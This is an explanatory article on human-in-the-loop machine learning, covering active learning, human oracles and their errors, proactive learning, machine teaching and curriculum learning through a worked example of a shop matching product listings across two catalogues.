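# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: people as sources of ground truth and people as sources of preference

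## The jobs people do in human-in-the-loop machine learning

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people contribute judgements while a model trains or while it works. A person may label photographs for the model to learn from, pick the examples that will teach it fastest, grade its output, or take over the cases it handles badly. The idea is about as old as artificial intelligence. In 1959 John McCarthy described an "advice taker", a program that people could improve by telling it things, and a year later J.C.R. Licklider published a paper on "man-computer symbiosis". The companies that train large language models use the same idea today when they ask people which of two answers is better and train the model towards the kind of answer people pick.

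### Basic terms

Most of these methods build on supervised learning. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the model predicts the answer for a record (one item to be judged, such as an image, a text or a pair of product listings), compares its prediction with the correct answer and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?* (2026), an explainer for people who work with data, describes this cycle and calls the correct answers by their usual name, ground truth. The answer attached to a record is its label, the person who supplies it is an annotator, and the labelled records a model learns from are its training set. After training, the model predicts labels for unlabelled records, a phase that Google's introductory course calls inference.

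A classifier is a model that sorts records into classes. Often there are only two: a positive class for whatever the builders are looking for, such as spam or a tumour, and a negative class for everything else. These classifiers usually produce a number between 0 and 1, which often serves as a confidence score, meant to show how likely the answer is to be correct. A threshold then turns the number into a yes or a no. If the threshold is 0.8, a record that scores 0.9 is classed as positive and one that scores 0.7 as negative. Even a classifier that runs unattended depends on a human judgement because, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* stresses, a person chooses this threshold and training does not produce it.

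### A shop with two catalogues

Suppose a shop buys a competitor and has to merge the two online catalogues. One lists a "Halden kettle, 1.7 L, steel", and the other lists a "HALDEN stainless jug kettle 1700 ml" with a paragraph about its automatic switch-off. The shop needs to know whether these are the same product. A clerk who is unsure can compare the model numbers on the boxes in the warehouse.

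If the products are the same, the merged catalogue needs only one description, so the shop also has to choose the better of the two. It can't settle this by looking at a box in the warehouse. One clerk prefers the short description because it gives the capacity at once, while another prefers the long one because customers worry about kettles that boil dry.

The matching question is also a good place to see how people measure a classifier. Let each catalogue hold 1,000 listings, and let 400 products appear once in each. There are then a million possible pairs, of which 400 match. A classifier that answers "different" every time is right about 99.96% of the pairs and finds nothing at all, which is why Google warns against judging a model by its accuracy when positives are rare. Two other measures do better:

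- Precision is the share of records marked positive that really are positive. If the classifier marks 450 pairs as matches and 360 of them are, its precision is 360/450, or 80%.
- Recall is the share of all real positives that the classifier marked. Here it found 360 of 400, or 90%.

Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, because the classifier marks fewer pairs as matches and misses more of the real ones. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false match removes a product from the catalogue, while a missed match leaves a duplicate that customers may barely notice, so this shop probably wants high precision. But it can't calculate precision or recall until someone has established which pairs match.

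Shops and hospitals use people for this kind of work. *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) explains that automated tools for aligning two databases often produce uncertain suggestions, because a database's structure never fully captures what its entries mean. It describes how crowdsourced workers help to resolve this uncertainty. The gains can be modest. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) lists one system for integrating knowledge bases whose F1 score, an average of precision and recall, rose from 84.3% to 86.6%.

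### Six arrangements between a person and a model

The shop could involve its clerks in several ways. *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) sorts existing approaches into six types. Saghafian and Idan advocate "centaurs", hybrids in which human intuition and an algorithm learn together, and they made the list to show how older methods fall short of that. The list is still useful to readers with no interest in centaurs, because the six types differ in ways that matter in practice.

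| Approach | Who chooses the records | What the person supplies | Does it change the model's weights? | What designers assume the person knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | The model | Labels for the records it asks about | Yes, through full or partial retraining | The correct label for any record |
| Interactive learning | The person, who controls which queries to take and which to answer | Labels, and often a view on whether the model needs more of them | Yes, in repeated small steps | The correct label, and often where the model is still weak |
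| Workload partitioning | A rule fixed in advance, or the model's own confidence score | Answers for the records that the model should not decide alone | Not as part of the method | The answer to hard or risky cases |
| Machine teaching | The person | A training set designed to convey the target | Yes, through training on that set | The true boundary between the classes |
| Curriculum learning | Nobody, since the training set is fixed | An order for the records, usually easy ones before hard ones | Yes, through the order of training | The task well enough to judge difficulty |
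| Meta-learning | Usually the developers, who draw a sample | Ratings or opinions that help to evaluate or adjust the model | No | Their own opinion, or how confident they are in it |

Active and interactive learning can produce identical labels, but they differ in who can choose the examples. In active learning, the classifier chooses which pairs a clerk labels, perhaps those it scores near 0.5. In interactive learning, the clerk might notice that the classifier keeps matching kettles to spare kettle lids and look for more pairs like that. Both approaches model the person as an oracle, whose answer to any query counts as the ground truth. Saghafian and Idan find active learning especially common in healthcare and finance, where most data is unlabeled and experts' time is expensive.

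Workload partitioning happens later, once the classifier is in use. The shop could let the model merge every pair that scores above 0.95, discard every pair below 0.05 and send the rest to a clerk. This approach tries to send the clerk as few pairs as possible without letting serious errors through, which is why it is popular in security and medicine. In some systems the person and the model both classify the same record, but usually the model handles most records and people handle a difficult minority.

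In machine teaching and curriculum learning, a person chooses or orders the examples a model learns from, but the two approaches require different amounts of knowledge. A machine teacher knows the decision boundary, the line that separates matching pairs from the rest, and picks examples that will make the model learn the same boundary. A malicious teacher can pick examples that make it learn a wrong one, so security researchers study the method as a form of attack. A curriculum designer only needs to know the trade well enough to say which products are easy to match, such as paperback books, and which are hard, such as phone cases.

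Saghafian and Idan use "meta-learning" for human feedback that improves a system without serving as training data. The name is confusing because elsewhere in the field it means training a model to become a better learner. Idan, for example, built an anomaly detector out of several models and used experts' opinions on a sample of records to decide how much each model's vote should count. Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez adjusted a model's confidence scores using people's confidence in their own predictions. In other projects, people rank a sample of a model's outputs by their own preferences.

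These six jobs overlap more than they appear to in a table. If the partitioning rule sends a pair to a clerk, the clerk answers "same product", and an engineer adds that answer to the training set that night, the shop has used one judgement for both workload partitioning and active learning. The clerk may never know whether a judgement changes the model's weights, because that depends on what the engineers do with it afterwards.

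### Other ways of sorting the field

Other researchers divide the field differently, and each division clarifies something that the six approaches leave vague. In *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023) classify approaches by who controls the learning process. In active learning the system keeps control, in interactive learning the person and the system work together more closely, and in machine teaching the person takes charge. This classification helps a project decide whom to hire, because a clerk who only answers questions needs to know about kettles, while one who directs the teaching also needs some idea of how the model learns.

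Control also matters to the people doing the work. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) say active learning assumes that humans "prefer acting as efficient labeling machines", an assumption they doubt. But workload partitioning has no obvious place on a scale of control over learning, because the model may have stopped learning. The scale also doesn't separate the shop's two questions, because a model can control the queries whether they are about identical products or better prose.

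Natarajan and colleagues classify systems by who makes the final decision. In their terms, a video site that recommends clips and takes corrections from people as it runs is a human-in-the-loop system, because the AI decides what to show. In their example of an AI-in-the-loop system, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee. The software flags the diabetes, and the physician either changes the prescription or replies that the pain is acute and has to be treated first. This is AI-in-the-loop because the physician would be treating the patient with or without the software.

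The distinction affects how a system is tested. Accuracy, precision and recall are reasonable measures where the AI decides. For software that assists a physician, Natarajan and colleagues want to know whether patients do better and whether the physician can understand the software's reasons. The usual problems differ too. Where the AI decides, its builders have to worry about biased or hostile advisers and work out whom to believe. Where the human decides, the builders also have to worry about how that person interprets the software's output, including a tendency to trust it only when it confirms what the person already thinks.

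The test of who decides is harder to apply when a system divides decisions between a model and a person. In the shop, the model makes the final decision on easy pairs and a clerk makes it on doubtful ones. The same difficulty arises in automated grading, an example from Natarajan and colleagues in which an instructor reviews the uncertain cases. They classify it as automation, although a person presumably decides the grade in those cases. They do allow that either kind of system can contain the other, so that spotting drug interactions might suit automation while the wider diagnosis does not. That seems right, so the answer to "who decides?" depends on how much of the process one is looking at.

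A scheme built around the form of the person's contribution gets closest to the difference between the shop's questions. Cui, Koppol and colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, use four types, which they illustrate with a warehouse robot that is learning to restock shelves:

- Showing: the teacher demonstrates where an item goes.
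- Categorizing: the teacher picks a label from a fixed set, such as a single rating for the robot's attempt.
- Sorting: the teacher ranks several options, for instance two ways of gripping a box.
- Evaluating: the teacher comments on parts of an action, or steps in to correct it as it happens.

The form of a question determines how much the robot can learn from one exchange. With ten possible movements, the robot can ask the teacher to rate any one of them, which gives ten possible questions, or to rank any two, which gives 45. Cui and colleagues measure the value of a question by its information gain, H(ω) − E[H(ω | c)]. Here ω stands for the model's weights, c for the teacher's answer, H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E for an average over the answers the teacher might give. For each question, the robot calculates how uncertain it would still be about its weights after each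 possible answer and averages the results. It then picks the question with the largest expected drop in uncertainty.

So preferences have their own category here, under sorting. Yet Cui and colleagues define human performance as the ability to give "accurate feedback", and they trace noise in the data to human error. This works well enough for the robot's grip, because a poor grip drops the box, but much less well for the two kettle descriptions. If two clerks rank them in opposite orders, at least one clerk has to count as noisy under a scheme that allows only for accuracy and noise, and there is no way to tell which. The information-gain formula does not help either, because an answer can narrow down the weights a great deal and still be mistaken, or be one clerk's taste.

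Other schemes follow the stages of building a system. Wang and colleagues divide the process into preparing data, constructing features, training the model, and assessing and explaining it. Wu and colleagues distinguish work on data, intervention in training, and the design of whole systems. These schemes are convenient for an engineer deciding where to add people, but they put the shop's two questions in the same category because both produce data.

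### A fact about the record, or the annotator's own view?

The shop could use any of the six arrangements to ask either of its questions. For example, a model could pick out the pairs of descriptions it is least sure about, a clerk could say which description in each pair is better, and the engineers could retrain the model on the answers. Most of the table would stay the same, but it isn't clear what "the correct label" in the last column would mean here.

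Saghafian and Idan come close to this problem. They write that the person is mainly a "service provider" in almost all the approaches they review, and that an oracle's answers supposedly always match some objective truth, whereas a person's own judgement is subjective. But they do not turn that contrast into a column, and workload partitioning shows why it would be hard to classify each approach this way. They mention workload partitioning, alongside meta-learning, as a setting in which people may give their own subjective input. They also explain its appeal by the low tolerance for error in fields such as medicine, which implies that the questions have right answers. Both descriptions can be true, because a partitioning rule may send a person questions that have a right answer or questions that ask for their own judgement.

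When a clerk clicks on the left-hand listing, the database stores the same character no matter which question was on the screen. Somebody still has to decide whether that character records a fact about the pair or the clerk's opinion of it.

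## People as oracles who answer a model's questions

A model's designers treat a clerk as an oracle when the model sends her a question, such as whether two listings show the same product, and then trains on whatever she answers. The term comes from theoretical computer science. In 1939, Alan Turing imagined a machine that could submit certain mathematical questions to an "oracle" and receive correct answers. He wanted to know what such a machine could compute with those answers, so he didn't explain how the oracle worked, except to say that it could not itself be a machine.

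### The oracle as a function

Let X be the set of all possible records and Y the set of labels, and assume a function f: X → Y gives every record its true label. An oracle is a source O for which O(x) = f(x) for every x in X. The learner has no direct access to f and estimates it from the oracle's answers.

*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) uses a version of this for yes-or-no questions. In a membership query, the learner submits a record and asks whether it belongs to some concept, such as "pairs that show the same product". An answer is correct if it matches f(x), an error if it is the opposite, and an omission if it is "don't know". A standard membership query allows only correct answers.

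An oracle's answer O(x) depends only on x. Even a clerk who knows kettles well can fall short of this, because her answers may change over a long shift or with the question she answered just before. The definition also assumes that f has a value for every record in X, including records nobody has seen.

### How the model picks its questions

Active learning usually starts with a few labelled records and a large pool of unlabelled ones. The cycle that Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes goes like this:

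1. Train a model on the labelled records.
2. Score every record in the pool by how informative its label would be.
3. Ask the oracle to label the record with the best score.
4. Add that record and its label to the training set.
5. Go back to step 1, and stop when the money runs out or the model is good enough.

The methods differ mainly in step 2. The simplest approach, uncertainty sampling, picks the record whose predicted label is least certain, and there are several ways to measure this uncertainty. For example, the shop's classifier might choose between "same", "variant" (the same kettle in another colour, say) and "different". For pair A it gives these labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. For pair B it gives 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Below, P(y) is the probability of label y, y₁ is the most probable label and y₂ is the runner-up.

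| Measure | Formula | Pair A | Pair B | Which pair the clerk sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − P(y₁), the larger the better | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| Margin | P(y₁) − P(y₂), the smaller the better | 0.05 | 0.15 | A |
| Entropy | −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), the larger the better | 1.23 bits | 1.54 bits | B |

Margin sampling picks pair A because the classifier gives "same" and "variant" nearly equal probabilities, even though it gives "different" almost none. Entropy takes all three labels into account, so it picks pair B, where none has a probability near zero. Settles suggests margin for reducing classification errors and entropy for improving the probabilities themselves, though experiments comparing the measures have given mixed results. With only two labels, all three measures pick the same record, the one whose probability is closest to 0.5.

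Query by committee chooses records by how much several models disagree about them, instead of by how uncertain one model is. The engineers train C models on the same labelled records, and each model votes on the label of every record in the pool. If V(y) is the number of votes for label y, the vote entropy is −Σ (V(y)/C) log₂ (V(y)/C). A three-to-two split among five models gives 0.97 bits, and a unanimous vote gives zero. Disagreement is useful because many different models can fit the labels collected so far, and labelling a record on which they disagree will rule some of them out. A variant uses the models' probabilities instead of their votes and measures how far each model is, on average, from the committee's consensus. Settles reports that committees of only two or three models have worked well.

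Both approaches can waste questions on unusual cases. A garbled listing may keep a score near 0.5 for months, even though labeling it would help the model little with other pairs. To address this, Settles and Craven multiplied a record's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool, so that the clerk sees pairs that are both uncertain and typical.

### Ten questions for 1,023 pairs

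A simple example shows how much well-chosen questions can save. Suppose the shop sorts 1,023 doubtful pairs from least to most similar, and a single cut separates the "different" pairs below it from the "same" pairs above it. The cut can lie in any of 1,024 places, counting the two ends.

The model first asks about pair 512. If the clerk says "same", every pair above it must be "same" too, and only the 511 pairs below are still in doubt. The next question leaves 255, then 127, 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, and the tenth question settles the last pair. Ten answers have labelled all 1,023 pairs. If the clerk had labelled ten pairs at random, well over a hundred would typically still be in doubt. (Someone who already knew the cut could convey it with just two examples, one on each side.)

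Settles uses the same kind of search to show what active learning could achieve. To reduce its error rate to ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels if the examples are drawn at random, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if it chooses them itself. He calls this a toy problem, with one dimension, two classes and no noise. For linear classifiers in general, a learner that chooses its examples may need just as many labels in the worst case.

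If the clerk is wrong 10% of the time, independently on each question, the probability that all ten answers are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A single wrong answer misplaces the cut, and how far depends on when she gives it. Suppose the true cut comes just after pair 300, and she mistakenly calls pair 512 "different". The search moves to the pairs above 512, where she correctly answers "same" nine times in a row, so it places the cut just after pair 512. This gives 212 pairs the wrong label, and none of her later answers contradicts the error. If her only error had been on the tenth question, only one pair would be mislabeled.

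The shop could ask each question five times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five answers are wrong, which happens about 0.9% of the time, so all ten majorities are right with probability 0.92. This takes 50 answers. Asking each question three times takes 30 answers but lowers that probability to 0.75. Both options need far fewer answers than labelling 1,023 pairs.

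Angluin and colleagues agree that repeating a question makes sense when the errors are independent, as they might be if the answers travelled over a noisy line. But they distinguish these from persistent errors, where the same question always gets the same answer. If the clerk believes that the steel and the brushed-steel kettle are one product, but the manufacturer sells them as two, she'll say "same" all five times. The shop will have paid for 50 answers that contain no more information than ten.

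A learner can sometimes catch a persistent error by asking related questions. If the clerk says "different" about pair 512 but "same" about pairs 480, 490 and 500, no single cut fits all four answers, so at least one is wrong. This doesn't help if she is consistently too willing to say "same". If she starts saying it after pair 250 when she should start after pair 300, her answers all agree with each other, and the search finds her mistaken cut exactly. To find the error, someone has to check her answers against another source, such as the boxes in the warehouse or a colleague who doesn't share her belief.

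Even a constant 10% error rate is probably too optimistic. The last few questions in the search are about pairs right next to the cut, and uncertainty sampling also picks pairs close to the boundary. As Angluin and colleagues note, psychologists have found that people are typically inconsistent about where a concept's boundary lies. People therefore often make the most labeling errors on the pairs that would be most useful for training the model.

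### Questions that nobody can answer

In 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried query learning on handwritten digits, with people answering the queries. They had earlier tested it on artificial problems where a target network supplied the labels, so every answer was correct by definition. In the digit experiment, their algorithm constructed its own images instead of choosing from a pool. Angluin and colleagues describe a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a "5" and a "7". People gave very inconsistent answers, and the attempt failed.

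The problem was the assumption that f has a value for every possible image. It would be odd to call those answers mistakes, because nobody had written a "5" or a "7" for the annotators to misread.

One solution is to limit queries to real records. The model can select them from a pool, or screen records as they arrive and select which ones to send to a person. The shop's classifier would then send people only pairs of listings that exist. Some of these pairs will still be ambiguous, but they won't be gibberish.

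Angluin and colleagues let the annotator answer "I don't know" in what they call a "limited" membership query. Under one of their standards of success, the finished model can classify those records either way, because if nobody can say whether a blur is a "5", it doesn't matter what the model calls it. They also found that if the learner can have its complete hypotheses checked, anything it can learn efficiently from a source that is sometimes wrong, it can also learn efficiently from one that sometimes says "I don't know", though whether the reverse is true was still an open question when they wrote. So the shop should give its clerks a "don't know" button. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, by Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, goes further, with an algorithm that uses abstentions as information.

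Constructed queries work well when an experiment supplies the label, because the experiment can give a result even for a combination nobody has tried before. Settles describes Ross King's "robot scientist", which chose a yeast mutant and a mixture of nutrients and then recorded whether the yeast grew. Choosing experiments this way cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with running them at random.

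### Dropping the four assumptions

Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, listed four assumptions behind ordinary active learning. The oracle is infallible, indefatigable (it always answers), individual (there is only one) and insensitive to costs (every answer costs the same, or nothing). They proposed "proactive learning" to do without them. Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, combined all four changes in one mathematical problem, which makes it clear what the learner has to know once each assumption goes:

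- If the oracle can be wrong, the learner needs the probability that a given person is right about a given record. One number per person isn't enough, since a clerk may be excellent on kettles and hopeless on phone cases.
- If the oracle can decline, the learner needs the probability that this person will reply about this record.
- If there are several oracles, the learner has to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask.
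- If costs vary, the learner needs a price for each combination of person and record, and a total budget.

To rank the records, Wray and Zilberstein multiply the probability of a reply by the probability that the reply is correct and by the estimated value of the label, then divide by the cost. Suppose a clerk always replies, is right 80% of the time and costs 10 cents a question, while a product manager replies 70% of the time, is right 99% of the time and costs a dollar. For a label of value 1, the clerk scores 8 and the manager 0.69. A clerk who answered by tossing a coin would still beat the manager with a score of 5, even though the answers would contain no information for the model, so the ratio clearly can't be the whole method. They leave the final choice of oracle to a planning step, which keeps a running estimate of how many labels so far are correct and rewards a high proportion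 of correct ones.

A laboratory under contract may guarantee an error rate, but for clerks these probabilities have to be estimated. Wray and Zilberstein suggest using part of the budget for a trial, grouping similar records and asking about one near the centre of each group. They assume that a person who doesn't reply about that record won't reply about similar ones either, which they admit is a strong assumption. In tests with five combinations of oracles, each on two datasets, their method matched or beat Donmez and Carbonell's.

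*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* covers the common case of a cheap helper and an expensive expert, such as a resident and a senior physician. The learner trains a second model, called a difference classifier, to predict which records the two would label differently, so that it can ask the expert only about those. This reduces the number of expert labels if the two agree on a constant fraction of the records near the decision boundary.

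Here the expert has become the oracle. Wray and Zilberstein also keep the function f, because the probability that a person is right only makes sense if there is a true label. Proactive learning handles people who are unreliable, expensive or busy, but it still assumes that each question has a correct answer.

### People who want to do more than answer

Unlike an ideal oracle, people mind being asked thousands of questions in a row. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) argues for studying the people who use learning systems and gives examples of systems that fail to take them into account. In discussion slides on the article, Krishna sums up one lesson as "Users are not Oracles that we can harass with questions". People also want to offer more than labels. They suggest features for the model to consider, which in the shop might include the model number printed on the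 box.

In class notes on the same article, Yan (2020) adds that people tend to give positive feedback, want to act as a model for the learner, and value being able to see what the system is doing. The tendency to praise can mislead a learner. If a clerk clicks "good" on a mediocre match to encourage the system, her click partly reflects the system's progress, and a learner that treats the click as O(x) will overrate the match.

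Interactive learning lets the clerk help choose the questions. She can skip pairs and find examples of her own, and she may be able to look at the new predictions after each round and decide when they are good enough. In some designs she can offer an example whenever she has a good one, so the system has to determine when to query her as well as what to query.

Letting people look through a model's output helps most with errors that the model makes confidently. If a classifier wrongly matches kettles with spare lids and gives those pairs a score of 0.97, uncertainty sampling skips them because the score is so high. The mistake can remain after hundreds of questions about more doubtful pairs, but a clerk scrolling through the proposed matches would probably spot it in minutes.

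But she will only find mistakes where she looks, and she may label forty lids when three would have been enough. So it seems sensible to let the model choose most of the questions near the boundary and let the clerk look for blind spots. This approach is harder to evaluate because the number of labels no longer reflects her effort. Natarajan and colleagues want interactive systems judged on calibration, fairness, explainability and whether people find them useful, as well as on accuracy.

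### Does active learning still save labels?

The early evidence was mostly favourable. In one of Settles's examples, a model learned to tell baseball posts from hockey posts on an internet forum. After 30 labels, it was 81% accurate with uncertainty sampling and 73% accurate with random selection. But he also reported failures. In 2007 Schein and Ungar showed that active learning sometimes needs more labels than random selection, and a year later Guo and Schuurmans found that standard strategies often did much worse than random selection when they chose records in batches. In 2009 Baldridge and Palmer found that active learning worked better with an expert labeller, but that a novice did better when the model didn't choose the questions. Settles acknowledged that publication bias might explain some of the successes.

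Language models then raised a more basic doubt about whether active learning is still needed, because a team that can cheaply get a million labels from a model has less reason to choose its questions carefully. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 138 who had run short of labelled data, 94% agreed that a lack of it was still a limiting factor in general. Only 30% thought that training data written by generative AI was a workable substitute in their own tasks.

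The survey also covered 33 active-learning projects with human annotators, all from 2020 or later. Respondents considered 91% of the projects successful but active learning effective in only 67%. When active learning disappointed them, they blamed unsuitable tools and the setup work more often than a failure to reduce effort. The methods were surprisingly traditional. Most projects used uncertainty sampling, which dates from 1994, and only two used a model with a billion parameters or more.

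These figures suggest that active learning was still useful, but they don't measure how many labels it saved. Romberg and colleagues asked people for their impressions and did not compare each project with a version that used random selection. They also emailed invitations to 601 people who had published papers on active learning and are likely to think well of it. They cite 2024 work by Ghose and Nguyen in which active learning could do worse than random selection, and they list the difficulty of predicting savings as one of the main obstacles to its use.

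They were also cautious about replacing annotators with language models, citing a 2025 study by Joachim Baumann and colleagues in which the models' labels led to wrong statistical conclusions in over a third of cases. That doubt may already be out of date for some tasks, since language models have improved a great deal since the survey closed. On this evidence, active learning probably still reduces the number of labels people must provide in projects that need human labels, but there are likely to be fewer such projects than in 2020.

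A language model is in some ways closer to Donmez and Carbonell's perfect oracle than any clerk is. It doesn't get tired, it almost always answers, and it costs about the same for every pair of listings. But its errors can be persistent, so asking it the same question five times may produce the same wrong answer each time. If the shop uses the model as the cheap helper and a person as the expert, it still has to work out which pairs are worth the expert's time.

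## People as designers of the training set

In the binary search, the clerk answers ten questions so that the model can locate the cut. If she already knows where the cut is, she can choose the training examples herself. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) describes this as the inverse of machine learning, because the teacher starts with the model she wants and looks for the best training set to produce it.

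People sometimes train a model on something they already know because they can't give it that knowledge directly. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) gives the example of a geologist who can tell igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks apart. She can't copy that knowledge into a student's head, so she picks rock samples to show the student. Similarly, a person may know exactly which facts she wants from a set of web pages but be unable to write the rule in a form a computer can use.

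Let A(D) be the weights that a learning algorithm A produces from a training set D, and let ω* be the weights the teacher wants. She looks for the D that minimises

distance(A(D), ω*) + η|D|

where |D| is the number of examples and η is the price of each one. A high price favours a short lesson that gets the model roughly right.

### How few examples can convey a rule?

Suppose again that the true cut comes just after pair 300 of 1,023. The teacher shows the model pair 300 with the label "different" and pair 301 with the label "same". Only one of the 1,024 possible cuts fits both examples, so the model must use that one. With a million pairs, the binary search would take 20 questions, while the teacher would still need two examples.

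Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this idea into a measure called the teaching dimension. Let C be the class of rules that the learner might adopt. A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled examples that fits this rule and no other rule in C. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

TD(C) = max min |T|

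The minimum is over all teaching sets T for a given rule, and the maximum is over all rules in C. For a single cut, the teaching dimension is 2, though the two cuts at the ends need only one example each. For example, showing that pair 1 is "same" proves that every pair is.

Other simple classes are much harder to teach. Suppose a supplier sends a list of 1,023 pairs, and the learner considers only two kinds of rule: "they all match" and "they all match except this one", with a separate rule for each possible exception. A teacher can convey "all except pair 88" by showing pair 88. But to convey "they all match" she has to show all 1,023 pairs, because each example rules out only one possible exception.

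Asking questions wouldn't help here, because Goldman and Kearns prove that a learner who must be able to identify any rule in C needs at least TD(C) questions in the worst case. This is because any series of answers that singles out a rule is itself a teaching set. They also show that finding the smallest teaching set is computationally hard in general. However, repeatedly adding the example that rules out the most remaining wrong rules gives a set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

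### What the teacher has to know about the learner

Goldman and Kearns assume only that the learner is consistent, meaning it adopts some rule in C that fits every example. This stops the teacher and learner from cheating with a private code, such as agreeing that the choice of pair 300 means "cut after 300" whatever its label. But the teacher still has to know what C contains. If the learner also considers rules with two cuts, it can fit the examples for pairs 300 and 301 and still decide that pair 1,000 is "different".

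In Zhu's version, the teacher needs to know the learning algorithm too. Suppose she wants to teach a model that delivery costs $2 a mile, and shows it a single one-mile delivery that cost $2. Ordinary least squares, which fits the data as closely as it can, learns the right price. Ridge regression shrinks its estimates towards zero. From one delivery of x miles that costs y dollars, it learns a price of xy/(x² + λ) dollars a mile, where λ controls the shrinkage. With λ = 1, it learns $1 a mile from the teacher's example.

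A teacher who knows this can show the model a one-mile delivery for $4, and it will learn $2 a mile, but her only example is then false. If she wants to use a true example, she can choose a ten-mile delivery for $20, from which the model learns about $1.98 a mile. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* points out that a teacher who doesn't know λ can't be sure of teaching the exact price with any finite set, though she can estimate λ by testing the learner's predictions.

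Watching the learner doesn't always reduce the number of examples a teacher needs. Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) show in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* that it doesn't reduce the number in the worst case if the learner may jump to any rule that fits the examples. It can reduce the number greatly if the learner prefers small changes to its current rule and several changes are equally small, because the teacher can see which change the learner made and choose the next example accordingly.

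### Teaching as a kind of programming

Simard, Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft Research used the same name for a different project in *Machine Teaching* (2017). They wanted people with no training in machine learning to be able to build models, so they defined the field's aim as making the teacher more productive. They describe a typical product team that writes labelling guidelines, pays outsiders to label perhaps 50,000 examples, discovers that the guidelines were wrong and starts again. Months later, the team may be unable to reproduce its model because nobody kept track of the labels.

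Simard and colleagues borrow their remedies from software engineering. The teacher breaks a problem into parts that she can test separately and keeps old versions of her labels, as a programmer keeps old versions of code. The researchers asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write the game Tetris. All said yes, and most were fairly sure they could do it within a month. Machine learning experts were much less confident that they could teach a computer to recognise kitchen utensils in that time. Simard and colleagues attribute the difference to the engineers' habit of dividing a large problem into small ones.

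The two senses of machine teaching place almost opposite requirements on the teacher. Zhu's teacher may need to know λ, but Simard's shouldn't have to know which algorithm is running, even if that reduces accuracy somewhat. Simard and colleagues also care more about saving the teacher's time than about keeping the training set small. Saghafian and Idan cite both traditions for a single definition, but their teacher knows the true boundary and only has to convey it, which places their work in Goldman and Kearns's tradition. Natarajan and colleagues use "machine teaching" in Simard's sense.

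### How people teach a robot

People don't seem to look for the smallest teaching set when left to themselves. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of everyday things along a ruler, between a building at one end and a toothbrush at the other, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each card. They then held up cards one at a time and told the robot the answer, using as few cards as seemed necessary. The participants didn't know that the robot only followed movement with its gaze and wasn't learning.

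The shortest lesson would have used only the two cards on either side of the participant's own boundary, but nobody started near it. Of the 31 participants, 20 started with the object they had rated most graspable and six with the least graspable, so 84% began at an extreme. On average, people used about eight cards.

Khan and colleagues classed 14 participants as following an "extreme" strategy, in which the teacher shows clear examples of both kinds and then moves towards the boundary between them. Another 14 mostly worked along the ruler in one direction. Three showed only graspable objects. All three were in the group that could explain their choices in ordinary language, so they may have felt they had already told the robot the rule.

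Most participants said they had wanted to start with clear examples. This can be sensible if the robot hasn't yet learned which feature matters. Two objects just either side of the boundary are almost equally graspable but may differ a lot in colour or weight, so the robot could easily learn to classify by colour instead.

Khan and colleagues modelled this with a learner that picks at random among all the one-feature rules that fit the examples so far. With ten features, nine of them irrelevant, the best first two examples are at about 0.94 and 0.06 on a graspability scale from 0 to 1. The model's formula gives an expected error of about 44% after these two examples, compared with 50% if the teacher starts at the boundary, so the early gain is small. As further examples rule out the irrelevant features, the best choices move towards the boundary.

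This theory explains the behaviour after the fact, and a robot that doesn't learn can't show whether the participants taught well. But the theory does make the testable prediction that people should start at the boundary when the objects differ in only one way. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* suggests that the learner could coach its teacher. The shop's model could prompt the clerk for the two most similar-looking cases that need different labels, and go back to selecting cases for her to label if she turned out to be a poor teacher.

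### Putting examples in order

Starting with clear cases is also the usual advice in curriculum learning, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 2009. A clerk might put listings with identical model numbers first and leave the steel and brushed-steel kettles until last. She can change only the order, so she can't leave out a misleading example.

The order of examples matters only if the learner updates its weights as it goes. An algorithm that processes the whole set at once produces the same model in any order. Starting with easy examples has some theoretical support. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* cites a proof that perceptrons, a simple kind of classifier, have better guarantees on how fast they learn if examples far from the boundary come first. Starting with easy examples can also help people. Khan and colleagues mention an experiment in which Japanese listeners learned to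 tell the English "r" from "l" more easily when they heard exaggerated versions first.

The hard part is measuring difficulty. Saghafian and Idan list common measures such as sentence length, the rarity of words and the number of objects in an image. A program can calculate all of these, so the person may contribute little more than the choice of measure. That choice still needs some judgement, because longer text isn't always harder. Two very long listings, for example, are easy to match if they have the same model number.

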